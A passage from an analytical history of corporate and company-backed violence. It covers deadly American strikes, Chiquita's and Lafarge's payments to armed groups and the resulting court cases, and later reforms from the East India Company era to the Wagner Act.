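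Their list for 1877 to 1947 has 282 events, 270 of them strikes. The other twelve were attacks on union organisers, attacks on rallies for jobs, and fights between unions. Lipold's follow-up study, *“Striking Deaths” at their Roots* (2015), gives a lower count of at least 244 deadly strikes but the same 1,129 deaths, possibly because it separates one strike from another differently. Both studies give minimum counts.

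The true death toll was probably higher. Families sometimes buried victims without an inquiry, and local officials could hide killings, especially in the South. The count also leaves out people killed for organising outside strikes. Lipold and Isaac found another 240 such deaths between 1916 and 1941, mostly of Black workers or members of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. The worst case was at Elaine, Arkansas, in 1919, where at least 200 Black farm labourers died after an attempt to organise sharecroppers.

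Lipold and Isaac could identify the victim's role in 602 of the strike deaths:

| Victims | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strikers, organisers and sympathisers | 385 | 64% |
| Replacement workers and other non-strikers | 71 | 12% |
| Bystanders | 61 | 10% |
| Law officers | 37 | 6% |
| Company guards and hired agents | 36 | 6% |
| Company executives and government officials | 12 | 2% |

The killers could be identified in 636 deaths. Strikers and union officials were responsible for about 18% of these. Police, soldiers, company guards, strikebreakers, vigilantes, gangsters and employers were together responsible for the other 82%, and public forces accounted for most of it. That combined figure cannot prove that the police were partisan, because it already counts them as opponents of labour. The roles of nearly half the victims are also unknown, and the better-documented strikes may not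 be typical.

### Violence by strikers

Some of the worst attacks came from the workers' side. In 1904 a dynamite explosion killed 13 strikebreakers waiting for a train at Cripple Creek, Colorado. In 1910 the union official John McNamara and his brother James bombed the *Los Angeles Times* building because its owner was hostile to unions, killing 20 people.

In 1922 a coal company at Herrin, Illinois, broke with a union that had been there for more than twenty years and brought in non-union workers. On 21 June its guards killed three strikers. The next day strikers captured the guards, strikebreakers and company officials and killed nineteen of them. Local juries acquitted the miners who stood trial. The union was powerful in the county, and its members seem to have had the protection employers had elsewhere.

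In *When Workers Shot Back*, Ovetz (2018) argues that workers took up arms when they had no legal or political way to settle their grievances. The conflict in West Virginia's coalfields fits this argument well. In 1920 Baldwin-Felts agents came to Matewan to evict miners' families from company houses. Police chief Sid Hatfield and the mayor sided with the miners, and a gunfight killed seven agents, two strikers and the mayor. In 1921 agents shot Hatfield dead outside a courthouse in a neighbouring county, and no court convicted them. Thousands of armed miners then marched towards Logan County, where coal companies paid many of the sheriff's deputies. They fought the deputies on Blair Mountain until 2,100 federal soldiers arrived. About 21 people died.

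Ovetz's argument fits Herrin less well. The miners there had an established union and local political influence, and they killed people who had already surrendered. Revenge, and confidence that no jury would convict them, may explain the killings better than a lack of alternatives.

### Why some strikes turned deadly

The economist Price Fishback studied more than sixty violent coal strikes and warned that "the norm was no violence at all" (quoted in Lipold). Even in the most violent decades, strikes in which someone died rarely made up more than 1% of all strikes in a year. An economic account would predict this, because a strike already costs the owner sales and the miners wages, and a gun battle adds to the losses of both.

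National figures give little support to the idea, also discussed by Fishback, that workers turn violent when the pay rises they expect do not come. Lipold compared yearly death totals from 1901 onwards with economic and political conditions and found fewer deaths in years when real wages fell, after allowing for other factors. Deaths were higher when unemployment and immigration were high and when employers made more use of Black strikebreakers. In such years, strikers were easier to replace and would have found it harder to get another job, so they had more to lose.

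Disputes over unions themselves seem to have been especially dangerous. Deaths rose when union membership grew quickly, but also when it shrank, which suggests that employers' campaigns against unions were as deadly as the unions' own campaigns for members. The number of strikes over union recognition predicted deaths less reliably. Disputes over unions may have been more dangerous because the two sides could compromise on pay but not on whether the employer recognised the union. Lipold's results come from national totals for fewer than fifty years, so they cannot show what happened at any particular mine or factory.

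Coal mining accounted for about a third of the recorded deaths. Many miners lived in isolated towns where the company owned the houses, the shop and sometimes the roads. Striking families could lose their homes as well as their income, and the nearest law officer might be a deputy paid by the company. The company could also keep organisers and reporters out as trespassers. In 1939 the La Follette Committee proposed banning armed company guards from operating outside their employer's premises, but in a company town those premises could include the streets where miners lived.

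But isolation cannot explain all the violence. Railway strikes accounted for another 18% of deaths, many of them in large cities. The railway strike of 1877 alone killed about 100 people and spread through places with mayors, newspapers and police.

Detective agencies had their own reasons to prolong conflict. They earned money only while employers feared their workers, and employers often relied on the agencies' own reports to learn what workers were planning. A spy who found no plot might soon lose his job. These incentives do not show how often agencies provoked violence. Weapons makers also benefited from conflict. In 1934 the president of Federal Laboratories told senators that a textile strike had raised his company's business by 5 to 10%, according to the United Press Association's *Arms Inquiry*.

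Violence may also have affected later strikes. Lipold found fewer deaths for up to three years after a massacre, perhaps because both sides had become more cautious. In coal, however, Fishback's evidence often suggests that one killing led to more. Miners in one valley knew the guards who had shot their neighbours, and often faced them again in the next strike.

### Courts, governors and troops

American governments had plenty of force. During the 1877 railway strike they called out 45,000 militiamen and 2,000 federal soldiers. Between 1886 and 1895 more than 75,000 troops took part in 118 interventions in labour disputes. Governments with this many troops could have disarmed a few hundred company guards, but they usually sent the troops to clear the way for trains or replacement workers. According to Lipold, government forces are not known to have killed a company official in a strike during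 these decades.

Judges helped employers by issuing injunctions, court orders that banned particular acts during a strike. Some judges banned picketing altogether because they regarded it as violent in itself. A peaceful picket could then become an offence, which gave police and troops a legal reason to remove strikers. Lipold finds some sign that injunctions slightly reduced deaths, perhaps because they ended some strikes in the employers' favour before a fight began.

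Employers could often count on officials who shared their fear of the labour movement, especially after 1877. The law was therefore usually enforced, but in employers' favour. Some remote mining valleys came closer to having no impartial authority, but even there the government could send soldiers when it chose to.

Changes in federal policy provide further evidence. After allowing for economic conditions, Lipold finds that 1919 to 1931, when policy was most hostile to unions, was the deadliest part of the period from 1901 to 1947. The years from 1932, when policy was friendlier and the Wagner Act of 1935 protected the right to organise, were the least deadly. Other things changed in those years, including the country's entry into the Second World War.

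### Strikebreaking in Europe

Millan and Saluppo describe private strikebreaking across Europe between the 1890s and the 1930s, and they reject the common view among historians that it was peculiarly American. In Germany, agents such as Friedrich Hintze and Karl Katzmarek led armed gangs of strikebreakers, and the police often cooperated with such gangs. In France, employers gave money and guns to the Jaunes, or "Yellows", an anti-socialist workers' movement whose members intimidated union leaders. The manager of the mines at Blanzy ran a private police force that kept secret files on thousands of employees. In Catalonia, some leading employers controlled the Somatén, a militia that helped soldiers and police against strikers.

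American strikes still seem to have been deadlier than those in France or Britain. Lipold and Isaac cite research suggesting that the rate of strike deaths was twice as high in the United States as in France, and that only one British striker had been killed since 1911. They warn that no other country has a comparable count, so these comparisons are rough.

European governments used troops freely, but some took more care to avoid deaths. France mobilised soldiers on a large scale between 1902 and 1906 and planned their use to prevent bloodshed. Britain deployed more than 58,000 troops during the national railway strike of 1911. Millan and Saluppo suggest that repression became politically damaging where workers could vote and labour parties were strong. Many American strikers could vote too, but they had no large labour party to vote for, so the right to vote alone cannot explain the difference.

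After the British strikes of 1911, middle- and upper-class volunteers in London formed the Volunteer Police Force to protect property and people from strike violence. The Liberal government opposed such groups, and the force could never carry out its plans.

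## Force supplied by others: payments to paramilitaries and requests to armies

At Homestead, the steel company gained more from the governor's militia, which it did not have to pay, than from the 300 guards it had hired. Companies in more recent wars have often been able to gain in a similar way from armed forces that others already had nearby. They could pay the commanders, ask a government to send troops, or keep operating while others fought.

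Using an existing force costs a company much less than raising a new one, because the fighters already have weapons and officers, and other businesses usually help pay for them. If the fighters kill someone, the company can also say that it gave no order. But the company gives up control. Unlike Abir, which could dismiss a sentry, it cannot dismiss a paramilitary commander, who has his own aims and may raise his price.

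A company's profit from violence does not prove that it took part. When gunmen drive farmers off their land, the price of that land falls for every buyer, including those who had no contact with the gunmen.

### Extortion, protection and partnership

A company that pays an armed group may have one of three relationships with it. In extortion, the company pays the group not to attack it. In purchased protection, the company pays for defence against a third party or for a service such as safe passage. In a partnership, the company and the group help each other gain at the expense of others, such as a union, a competitor or neighbouring farmers.

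Suppose a plant earns 100 a year in a peaceful district, and an armed group asks for 20. If the company refuses, an extortionist will destroy the plant. A seller of protection will leave it to bandits who take half its earnings. A partner offers to break the union and scare off a competitor, which would raise earnings to 140. The company's yearly earnings would then be:

| Relation | If it pays | If it refuses | If the group had never existed |
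|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Purchased protection | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Partnership | 120 | 100 | 100 |

Paying is the best choice in every row, so knowing that a company paid does little to distinguish the relations. The last column is more useful for this, since an extorted company would be better off if the group had never existed, but the customer and the partner would be worse off.

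In practice, groups often mix these relations. A militia that keeps guerrillas away may also punish businesses that refuse to contribute, much like Lane's princes. Which relation applies may matter very little to people outside the deal, because the militia can buy the same rifles with the money either way.

Courts and historians cannot directly observe why a company paid an armed group, so they rely on indirect evidence. A threat before the first payment points to extortion. The absence of a spoken threat is weaker evidence against it, because a commander known for massacres does not need to threaten anyone. Haggling over the price shows little, since victims of extortion haggle too. The company's requests are usually more revealing. A victim mostly wants the group to leave it alone, a customer wants the group to keep a road open, and a partner wants the group to act against someone else.

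Companies tend to hide these payments and not report them to the police. This suggests that managers knew the payments were improper, but a frightened manager who thought the police sided with the gunmen would do the same.

The decision to stay is the hardest evidence to interpret. If the company in the first row could sell the plant and earn 60 a year from the proceeds, it would earn more by staying and paying, which would leave it 80. It would be a victim of extortion, but it would also be staying for the money. Much of the litigation over Chiquita and Lafarge is about whether a company in that position can still call itself a victim.

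A partnership between a business and paramilitaries is easier to recognise when the business ends up with something the paramilitaries took. El Colombiano's *30 años después, restituyen 332 hectáreas despojadas por ‘paras’* (2026) reports a court order returning 332 hectares in Urabá, north-western Colombia, to twelve families. Paramilitaries had taken the land about 30 years earlier in alliance with the Fondo Ganadero de Córdoba, a cattle-ranching fund.

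### Chiquita and the guerrillas

The American company Chiquita grew bananas in Urabá and around Santa Marta, on Colombia's Caribbean coast, through its subsidiary Banadex. Chiquita began paying armed groups in the late 1980s, starting with left-wing guerrillas. The National Security Archive, a Washington research organisation that publishes declassified documents, used company records to trace about $857,000 in payments to guerrilla groups between 1992 and 1996. The largest recipients were the FARC and the ELN, the country's two main rebel armies.

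The company treated these payments as a regular expense, agreeing a yearly total and due dates with each group. It gave the groups colour codes and recorded the payments as "chopped wood" or "gasoline". In 1993 the company bargained the ELN down from 20 million pesos to 12 million, which the person approving the payment still thought was too much. John Ordman, a regional manager, later told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that anyone who just paid what they were told would "end up paying a filthy fortune".

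Much of this looks like extortion. One guerrilla faction kidnapped a person connected with Chiquita to show that it expected a separate deal, and another hijacked the company's trucks. But Chiquita also wanted favours. Records from May 1993 show that Banadex managers sought an understanding that the FARC would not "block anything we do with the sindicato" (the labour union), and hoped for the same from the ELN.

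Chiquita also gave money to Esperanza, a political movement of former guerrillas, and to its armed offshoot, the Comandos Populares. In 1996 the company's head of security told auditors that Esperanza had "helped us out a lot with the labor issue". The Comandos later merged with the paramilitaries.

People on both sides described the guerrilla payments inconsistently. A senior Chiquita executive, Robert Kistinger, testified in 2000 that guerrillas had extorted the company, yet drafts of internal memos show that officials preferred the term "citizen security payments". Francisco Caraballo, who led one of the guerrilla factions and had an obvious reason to play down coercion, said that his group imposed fees but that most of them were "a kind of agreement".

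### The Convivirs and the AUC

Paramilitaries led by Carlos Castaño and his brother Vicente arrived in Urabá in 1995 to drive out the guerrillas. In 1997 they joined with similar groups to form the United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia, or AUC, an illegal army. The AUC collected much of its money through Convivirs, private security companies that the Colombian government licensed to assist the police and army. Businesses could therefore fund the AUC by writing cheques to a legal company. The licences made this look like force delegated by the state, but they did not permit the massacres that the AUC carried out.

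A 2025 judgment against former banana executives, from Colombia's Juzgado Sexto Penal del Circuito Especializado de Antioquia, sets out the prosecutors' account of the scheme. According to prosecutors, the region's banana traders, including Banadex, deducted three US cents each week for every box they exported, with the growers' written permission, and deposited the money in the Convivirs' accounts. The sum was small for any one exporter because the whole industry shared the cost.

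Because the AUC charged a fee per box, it also earned more when the plantations exported more. Like Olson's stationary bandit, it had a reason to keep the businesses that paid it running. The AUC and the exporters therefore had a common interest in ending strikes and guerrilla attacks, even if nobody ever discussed it.

In March 2007 Chiquita pleaded guilty in the United States to dealing with a terrorist organisation and agreed to pay a $25 million fine. The Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty to Making Payments* (2007) gives figures for the AUC payments, which can be set beside those from the company's earlier records:

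| Period | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | Guerrilla groups | about $857,000 |
| 1996 | Convivirs | about $22,000 |
| 1997 to February 2004 | AUC | over $1.7 million, in more than 100 payments |
| of which after the US listed the AUC as terrorist in September 2001 | AUC | over $825,000, in 50 payments |
| of which after Chiquita told the Department of Justice in April 2003 | AUC | over $300,000, in 20 payments |

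Chiquita paid the AUC roughly $200,000 a year before the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation, and about $340,000 a year afterwards. The greater legal risk evidently did not make the company pay less. Perhaps the AUC was demanding more and Chiquita felt unable to refuse, or managers did not take American law very seriously.

Internal papers quoted in the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2007) contain some evidence for both explanations. In early 1997 one officer called the payments a "cost of doing business in Colombia". In June a senior Banadex officer approved another payment with the comment "No alternative. But next year needs to be less." In September 2000 a company lawyer told the board's audit committee that the money was going to the AUC. Notes of the meeting describe the payments as "not a voluntary decision (extortion)". One director asked whether the company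 could reduce the amount per box, but the notes record no discussion of stopping or of telling any government.

In February 2003 Chiquita's outside lawyers told it to stop paying. One said that a duress defence "can wear out through repetition" and that Chiquita should leave Colombia. At a board meeting in April, a director recommended that the company consider leaving. The board decided instead to tell the Department of Justice about the payments, and Banadex kept making them. Department officials told Chiquita's executives that the payments were illegal and could not continue, but acknowledged that the issue was complicated. In December a director wrote to colleagues that they appeared to be "committing a felony".

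The payments ended in February 2004, soon after a new chief executive, Fernando Aguirre, took over. In June Chiquita sold Banadex, which had been its most profitable operation a year earlier.

### The duress defence

Chiquita has long maintained that the AUC extorted it. Its main evidence is a 1997 meeting at which Castaño told Charles Keiser, the general manager of Banadex, to pay through a Convivir. In the 2007 case, American prosecutors accepted that Castaño had implied that refusing could lead to attacks on the company's staff and property. But they rejected the defence because Banadex could have legally avoided the threat by withdrawing from Colombia.

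In June 2024, a Florida jury found Chiquita liable in eight of nine test cases chosen from hundreds of claims by relatives of people the AUC had killed. The National Security Archive (2024) reports that the jurors thought Chiquita had not proved that the AUC actually threatened it or that it had no reasonable alternative to paying. Keiser testified that the company was paying Convivirs well before he met Castaño and that the meeting had almost no effect on the decision to pay. Several witnesses, including Keiser, said that the AUC had never threatened or attacked the company.

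The Archive's Michael Evans was a witness for the families, so its account of the trial is not neutral. But Evans worked from Chiquita's own records. They show payments to Convivirs from 1995, two years earlier than the company had admitted, so a threat in 1997 cannot explain why the payments began.

The Archive's earlier research found about $22,000 in Convivir payments for 1996, whereas the AUC received an average of about $240,000 a year from 1997. Either Castaño's message or the AUC's conquest of Urabá could explain the increase. The dates therefore weaken the duress defence, but they do not rule out that the company paid out of fear.

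Colombian officials have also disagreed about whether the banana executives acted under duress. In March 2012 a prosecutor closed the investigation into them on the grounds that they had. A more senior prosecutor reopened it that December. In July 2025 the court in Antioquia convicted seven former Chiquita and Banadex managers and staff, including Keiser, and sentenced each to 11 years and three months in prison. It acquitted three executives of another banana company, Banacol.

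Cote (2025), in *Details of the Sentence That Convicted Chiquita Executives for Financing the AUC*, describes the reasoning of the judge, Diana Lucía Monsalve. She held that a threat excuses a payment only if it is "imminent and insurmountable". She noted that the executives had paid guerrillas before, knew which groups controlled the area and never urgently alerted the authorities. She also argued that they could have asked the US Treasury's sanctions office to authorise payments while the company left the country safely. This is a good answer to the claim that stopping the payments would have endangered employees, at least for the period after the AUC was listed in 2001, since earlier payments did not need the office's permission.

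Chiquita could leave Urabá by selling its farms, which strengthens the case against the company, but its withdrawal might have done little to protect people there. Most plantation workers could not easily leave, and a sale did not guarantee that the payments would stop. Prosecutors said that one of the region's banana traders kept paying for several years after the AUC's local unit demobilised in 2004.

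Monsalve criticised the prosecutors for pursuing only middle managers, even though the defendants said the US head office had approved the payments. The American plea agreement punished the company without convicting any individual.

### What Chiquita got for its money

The Department of Justice found that Chiquita never received any security services. No Convivir supplied it with guards, patrols, fences or training. Yet the Fiscalía General de la Nación (2025), Colombia's prosecution service, says that the company paid for the security of its crops, buildings and workers. These statements can both be true, because the AUC may never have guarded a Chiquita farm, but it drove the FARC out of the region, and the company stopped paying guerrillas. In a handwritten memo that the families' lawyer showed the jury, a company lawyer recorded local staff saying that they needed the payments because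 they could not get "the same level of support from the military".

Marco Simons, the families' lead lawyer, told Democracy Now! that Chiquita "essentially had a partnership with the paramilitaries", who pacified the region for the company. The AUC certainly attacked people whom a banana company might have wanted removed, and former AUC commander Hebert Veloza has said that one of the group's aims was to eradicate workers' movements it considered subversive. But in Chiquita's papers, the clearest requests for help with unions concern the guerrillas and Esperanza, not the AUC. There is therefore strong evidence that Chiquita bought protection, but much less that it helped choose the AUC's targets.

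Chiquita's appeal against the $38.3 million verdict also raises the difficulty of showing that a particular person died because of the company's payments to the AUC, even if it made them knowingly. Courthouse News reports that the political scientist Oliver Kaplan, an expert witness for the families, attributed 90% of murders in the victims' municipalities between 1997 and 2007 to paramilitaries. That estimate makes the AUC the likely killer in most cases, but it doesn't measure what Chiquita's money contributed. The AUC had many other sources of income and might have committed the same murders without Chiquita's payments.

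The appeal court heard arguments on 30 January 2026. According to Freshfields' *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026), a commentary from a law firm that advises multinationals, Chiquita argues that Florida law requires proof that the killings would not have happened without its conduct. The families say it is enough that the company gave substantial assistance and could foresee the harm. Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026) reports that two of the judges questioned whether the jury was instructed correctly. A reversal might lead to a new trial instead of clearing the company, but the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. There is no sign yet of an appeal ruling in the Colombian case either.

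### Lafarge in Syria

The French cement company Lafarge acquired an unfinished plant at Jalabiya, in northern Syria, when it bought an Egyptian firm's cement business. The purchase added to its debts, and Lafarge was counting on the plant for income once production began in 2010. Civil war broke out in 2011. Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) says that other French companies stopped work in Syria from July 2012. Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff but kept the plant running with Syrian employees.

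Rival armed groups soon had checkpoints throughout the area around the plant. In 2013 and 2014, Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary paid three of them through intermediaries: Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026), put the total at €5,593,897. This included "security" payments for the free movement of staff and goods, fees for the intermediaries, tolls that customers paid on the road, and payments to suppliers under the groups' control. The groups therefore profited from the sale of raw materials for cement as well as from charging for passage.

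On 13 April 2026 the court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. It sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five. It fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for that offence. It also imposed a fine of €4.57 million on Lafarge and four former executives for breaking sanctions.

The court rejected the defendants' argument that the armed groups were extorting them. The judges said that the many emails in evidence showed no extortion, and that Lafarge could have closed the plant when the groups first demanded money. Herrault had negotiated with Islamic State for an agreement that would be profitable for the plant. The court also rejected the claim that the French state had asked Lafarge to stay in Syria for intelligence or diplomatic purposes.

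The presiding judge, Isabelle Prévost-Desprez, said the company had gained open roads, passes for lorries and workers, raw materials, and relief from Turkish competitors. Most of this fits purchased protection, if protection includes the right to use a road that the seller could otherwise block. But relief from competitors is a protection rent in Lane's sense, which brings the arrangement closer to partnership.

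Coercion was still part of daily life at the plant. Former employees told the court about snipers, kidnappings for ransom, and managers who threatened to dismiss anyone who did not come to work. The defence had said that keeping the plant open was in the employees' interest, which Prévost-Desprez called a "fallacious pretext". The executives who decided to keep the plant open were mostly far from the checkpoints and the danger their employees faced. The payments protected the plant only until 19 September 2014, when Islamic State captured it.

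French law did not require the judges to decide exactly what relationship Lafarge had with the groups. They accepted that the defendants did not share the groups' beliefs, but held that knowing where the money was going was enough. They did not rule on the former employees' own injuries, because French courts treat terrorist financing as an offence against the public interest alone. Investigating judges are still examining whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity.

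None of the convictions is final. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026) carries a report that Lafarge and all eight co-defendants appealed. Lafont and Herrault had gone to prison straight from the courtroom, but the Cour d'appel de Paris released them under judicial supervision on 26 May (*Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme*, 2026). That decision concerned only whether they needed to be in custody before the appeal. The appeal will re-examine the facts, so the judges could view the extortion defence differently.

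### Lundin Oil and the Sudanese army

A company may not have to pay anyone to get force from a government. It can ask for soldiers, which is normally legal, and leave the government to decide what they do. In 1928, Colombian soldiers massacred striking banana workers in Colombia. The Tico Times' *Chiquita Executives Convicted in Colombia for Financing Death Squads* reports that historians have linked the massacre to the United Fruit Company, Chiquita's forerunner.

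In 1999, during Sudan's second civil war, the Swedish company Lundin Oil found oil in Block 5A, an area now in South Sudan. Swedish prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin, then the chief executive, and Alex Schneiter, then a vice-president, of asking the Sudanese government to put its army in charge of security there. They allege that the army and an allied militia then took control of the area by bombing it, shooting civilians from helicopters, plundering villages and burning crops, according to Justice Info's *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs*.

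Both men deny the charges of complicity in war crimes and dispute the prosecutors' account of the company's relationship with the government. The trial opened in September 2023 and became the longest in Swedish history. In March 2026 prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter.

The Stockholm District Court has not yet given its verdict. It postponed the judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because the judges need more time to write it, according to its notice *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (Stockholms tingsrätt, 2026).

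This case concerns requests to a government's army, whereas Chiquita's and Lafarge's concerned payments to illegal groups. A request for security could mean guards at a drilling site or the conquest of a district, so the case depends heavily on what the executives asked for and what they knew the army would do. The government was also at war and had its own reasons to want control of an oil field. If it would have attacked anyway, the company may have benefited from the violence without causing it, and the company's responsibility would then depend more on whether it had encouraged the attacks.

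Prosecutors have tried to quantify the benefit. In *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023), Orrön Energy, the successor to Lundin Oil, announced that prosecutors were seeking about 2.38 billion Swedish kronor from it in alleged gains. The company disputes both the claim and their calculation. Any such calculation needs an estimate of what the oil rights would have been worth if the army had stayed away, which corresponds to the last column in the invented example.

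### Drummond and the limits of evidence from lawsuits

These cases can remain uncertain after many years in court, as with the American coal company Drummond. The American lawyer Terry Collingsworth sued it, alleging that it had financed paramilitaries in Colombia and asked them to kill people. Drummond denied this and sued Collingsworth and the organisation International Rights Advocates.

Two of Drummond's cases have now ended in its favour. Semana's *Justicia de EE. UU. condena a abogado estadounidense por difamación* (2026) reports that American courts found against Collingsworth over defamation and false witnesses. Its account comes from an interview with Drummond's lawyer, Paula Cadavid, so it gives only the company's view of the rulings. Drummond executives have been on trial in Colombia since 2023 over alleged ties to paramilitaries in the department of Cesar.

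The American rulings are important evidence in Drummond's favor. Defamation generally requires a false statement, so a finding of defamation weakens the accusations more than a defeat on a technicality would. But the Colombian court has to decide a criminal case on the evidence before it, and unreliable witnesses in one case do not discredit every other witness or document. For now, it would be unsafe to conclude either that Drummond paid for violence or that it certainly did not.

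Witness testimony is a general weakness of these cases because the people who know most about a secret deal with paramilitaries are often former paramilitaries themselves. Many hope for shorter sentences in return for confessing, which gives them a reason to tell the truth but also to give investigators the names they want. Lawyers on both sides may pay witnesses' expenses or help their families, and a court then has to decide whether this was assistance or a bribe. Chiquita argues in its appeal that the trial judge wrongly excluded evidence of witness tampering.

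Guilty pleas have a different weakness, because the two sides negotiate the facts stated in them. Chiquita's 2007 plea dated the first AUC payments to 1997, after the meeting with Castaño, which suited the company's claim that it had acted under threat. The earlier Convivir payments became important only when the families' case went to trial.

Records that a company made for its own use are usually better evidence because they were not written to persuade a jury. Few cases have as many of these records as Chiquita's. The National Security Archive sued under American freedom of information law to get them, and Chiquita tried and failed in court to stop their release.

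## What ended company violence

Courts ruled on Chiquita's and Lafarge's payments only after the payments had stopped, so the rulings cannot have ended them. Older cases are more useful for learning what ends company violence, because governments added restraints at known dates. If violence fell soon after a new restraint, the restraint may have been the cause. But changes in prices, wars and governments could also explain the fall, and company violence can also end because a state takes it over.

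### British control of the East India Company

Parliament intervened in the English East India Company's affairs after the company nearly collapsed in 1772. According to Banglapedia's *Regulating Act, 1773*, the famine in Bengal had also alarmed Lord North's government. Parliament declared in the preamble to the 1773 Act that the company's charters had proved "not to have sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses" (reproduced in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations*).

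The Act put Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, who decided by majority vote and supervised the company's other Indian governments. This arrangement did not work well. Most of the council opposed the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and some members took bribes, according to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*. In 1775 the government of Bombay started a war with the Marathas without the council's approval.

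Parliament also provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta to protect Indians from oppression by Europeans. But Parliament never defined the boundary between the court's powers and the council's, and the older history *Hastings's Administration* describes the resulting conflict. In 1775 the court sentenced Nanda Kumar, an Indian official who had accused Hastings of corruption, to death for forgery.

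The India Act of 1784 was stricter. It created a Board of Control, headed by a senior minister, to direct how the company governed its territories. Company officials had to declare their property and could no longer accept presents from Indians. Those who took bribes risked dismissal, prison and the loss of their fortunes. These rules were aimed directly at the kind of profit Robert Clive had made from replacing a nawab.

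In the 1784 Act, Parliament also called schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and the policy of this nation", according to the encyclopedia entry *Pitt's India Act*. Yet the company defeated Mysore in 1799, the Marathas in 1818 and the Sikh rulers of Punjab in 1849. The governors-general who fought these wars answered to British ministers. The Act probably made it harder for officials to start a war for private gain, but it left the company's army in place.

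Hastings's impeachment tested whether Parliament could punish an official after the fact. The House of Commons charged him with corruption and with extorting money from Indian rulers, and Edmund Burke led the prosecution. The trial opened in the House of Lords in 1788, three years after Hastings had left India, and ended in 1795 with his acquittal on every charge. The long and expensive trial may have frightened other officials, but it showed them that a conviction was hard to get.

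In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and British forces killed very large numbers of people while suppressing the rebellion. The next year Parliament ended company rule and transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. The company had stopped trading more than twenty years earlier. The transfer ended company violence in India by definition, because the company no longer governed. Violence continued under the Crown, whose Indian Army soldiers shot dead at least 379 people at a gathering in Amritsar in 1919.

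### The Congo reform campaign

The campaign against Leopold's rubber system began partly with shipping records. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships from the Congo arrived full of rubber and ivory but returned carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. In 1904 he founded the Congo Reform Association, which publicised missionaries' testimony and Alice Seeley Harris's photographs.

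Under this pressure Leopold issued new rules in 1906. One decree banned the African foremen and sentries of private companies from carrying guns. Others required officials to get permission before using force and to report what their troops had done. When Belgium took over the colony in 1908, its parliament also banned forced labour for private companies.

In *After Red Rubber*, Van Oost and Henriet used official reports and personnel files to find out what then happened in Aruwimi, a northern district about twice the size of Belgium. Its main company, the Compagnie du Lomami, had 43 commercial agents in 1908, which was more than the number of state officials in the whole district. The state kept a small police corps in the company's territory, and the company paid part of the cost.

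The company kept using guns. In March 1908 a European agent led an armed party against the village of Bolanda, whose people fought back and killed him. That August officials found that another agent had been sending workers with rifles into villages and had twice the permitted number of bullets. Belgium did not formally take over until November, so these incidents show only that the 1906 gun ban was failing. Similar reports continued under Belgian rule. In 1911 villagers were shooting arrows at agents from one trading post, and the agents were firing on the villagers. In 1912 an agent shot a villager named Ifulufulu for waking him by shouting.

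Belgian officials responded by supervising the company's territory more closely, and in 1912 the authorities arrested five company agents after British consuls complained. The district commissioner called the company "a true state within a state". Belgian officials wrote most of the surviving evidence, and they had a motive to blame the company for unrest that their own taxes and labour demands also caused.

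In these years, the state's own violence was worse than any company violence the study reports. In April 1910 the district commissioner, Lund, took command of an attack on villages around a police post in the company's territory. One officer later recalled Lund's order to "kill as many natives as you can". The soldiers killed 167 men, women and children. Another operation in the district that year killed 258 people. Lund told his officers to leave the incriminating details out of their reports, but his superiors noticed inconsistencies and investigated. The government did not prosecute Lund or his officers after they returned to Europe.

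Such operations also helped the company. Its agents told the police corps about villages that resisted, and the soldiers then counted the inhabitants, moved them closer to roads and imposed taxes or labour duties. Van Oost and Henriet conclude that the government increased its presence to gain control of the territory, not to limit violence. They compare this to Weber's account of a state claiming a monopoly on force.

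Forced rubber collection ended in Aruwimi, but the reforms may have contributed little to this. The government abolished the rubber tax in stages between 1909 and 1912, when the vines were nearly gone and plantation rubber from elsewhere was cheaper. The district's tax rubber fell from about 184 tonnes in 1907 to under 13 tonnes in 1911, partly because the tax was being abolished. The company had been losing money since 1907 and later moved into plantations and mining, where it used other kinds of forced labour.

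The study covers only one district and concentrates on incidents that left extensive records, so it cannot show how common violence was across the Congo before and after 1908. It does show that two large massacres were possible under a government that had taken over the colony in the name of moral reform. Exposure seems to have led officials to explain their violence more than to stop it.

### From the Anti-Pinkerton Act to the Wagner Act

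The first federal response to Homestead was quick but weak. Congress passed a temporary version of the Anti-Pinkerton Act in August 1892, a month after the battle, and made it permanent in March 1893, according to the US government's audit office (GAO 1980). The act restricts only government hiring, and courts have read it narrowly, as covering only firms that offer "quasi-military" forces for hire. GAO's *Brian X. Scott* (2006) rejected a complaint that army contracts for armed guards in Iraq broke the law.

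State laws restricted some company forces and allowed others. Fishback (2020), in *Rule of Law in Labor Relations, 1898-1940*, finds that 15 states had laws against hiring armed guards in 1914, but the federal government's 1924 list included only nine. By then, 22 states had passed laws that made company police legal.

The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a way to win recognition for a union without a strike. If most workers at a firm voted for a union, the employer had to bargain with it. A new National Labor Relations Board ran the elections and heard complaints. Employers had less to gain from violence, because guards could break a picket line but could not overturn a vote. The board could also issue orders against employers who dismissed organisers.

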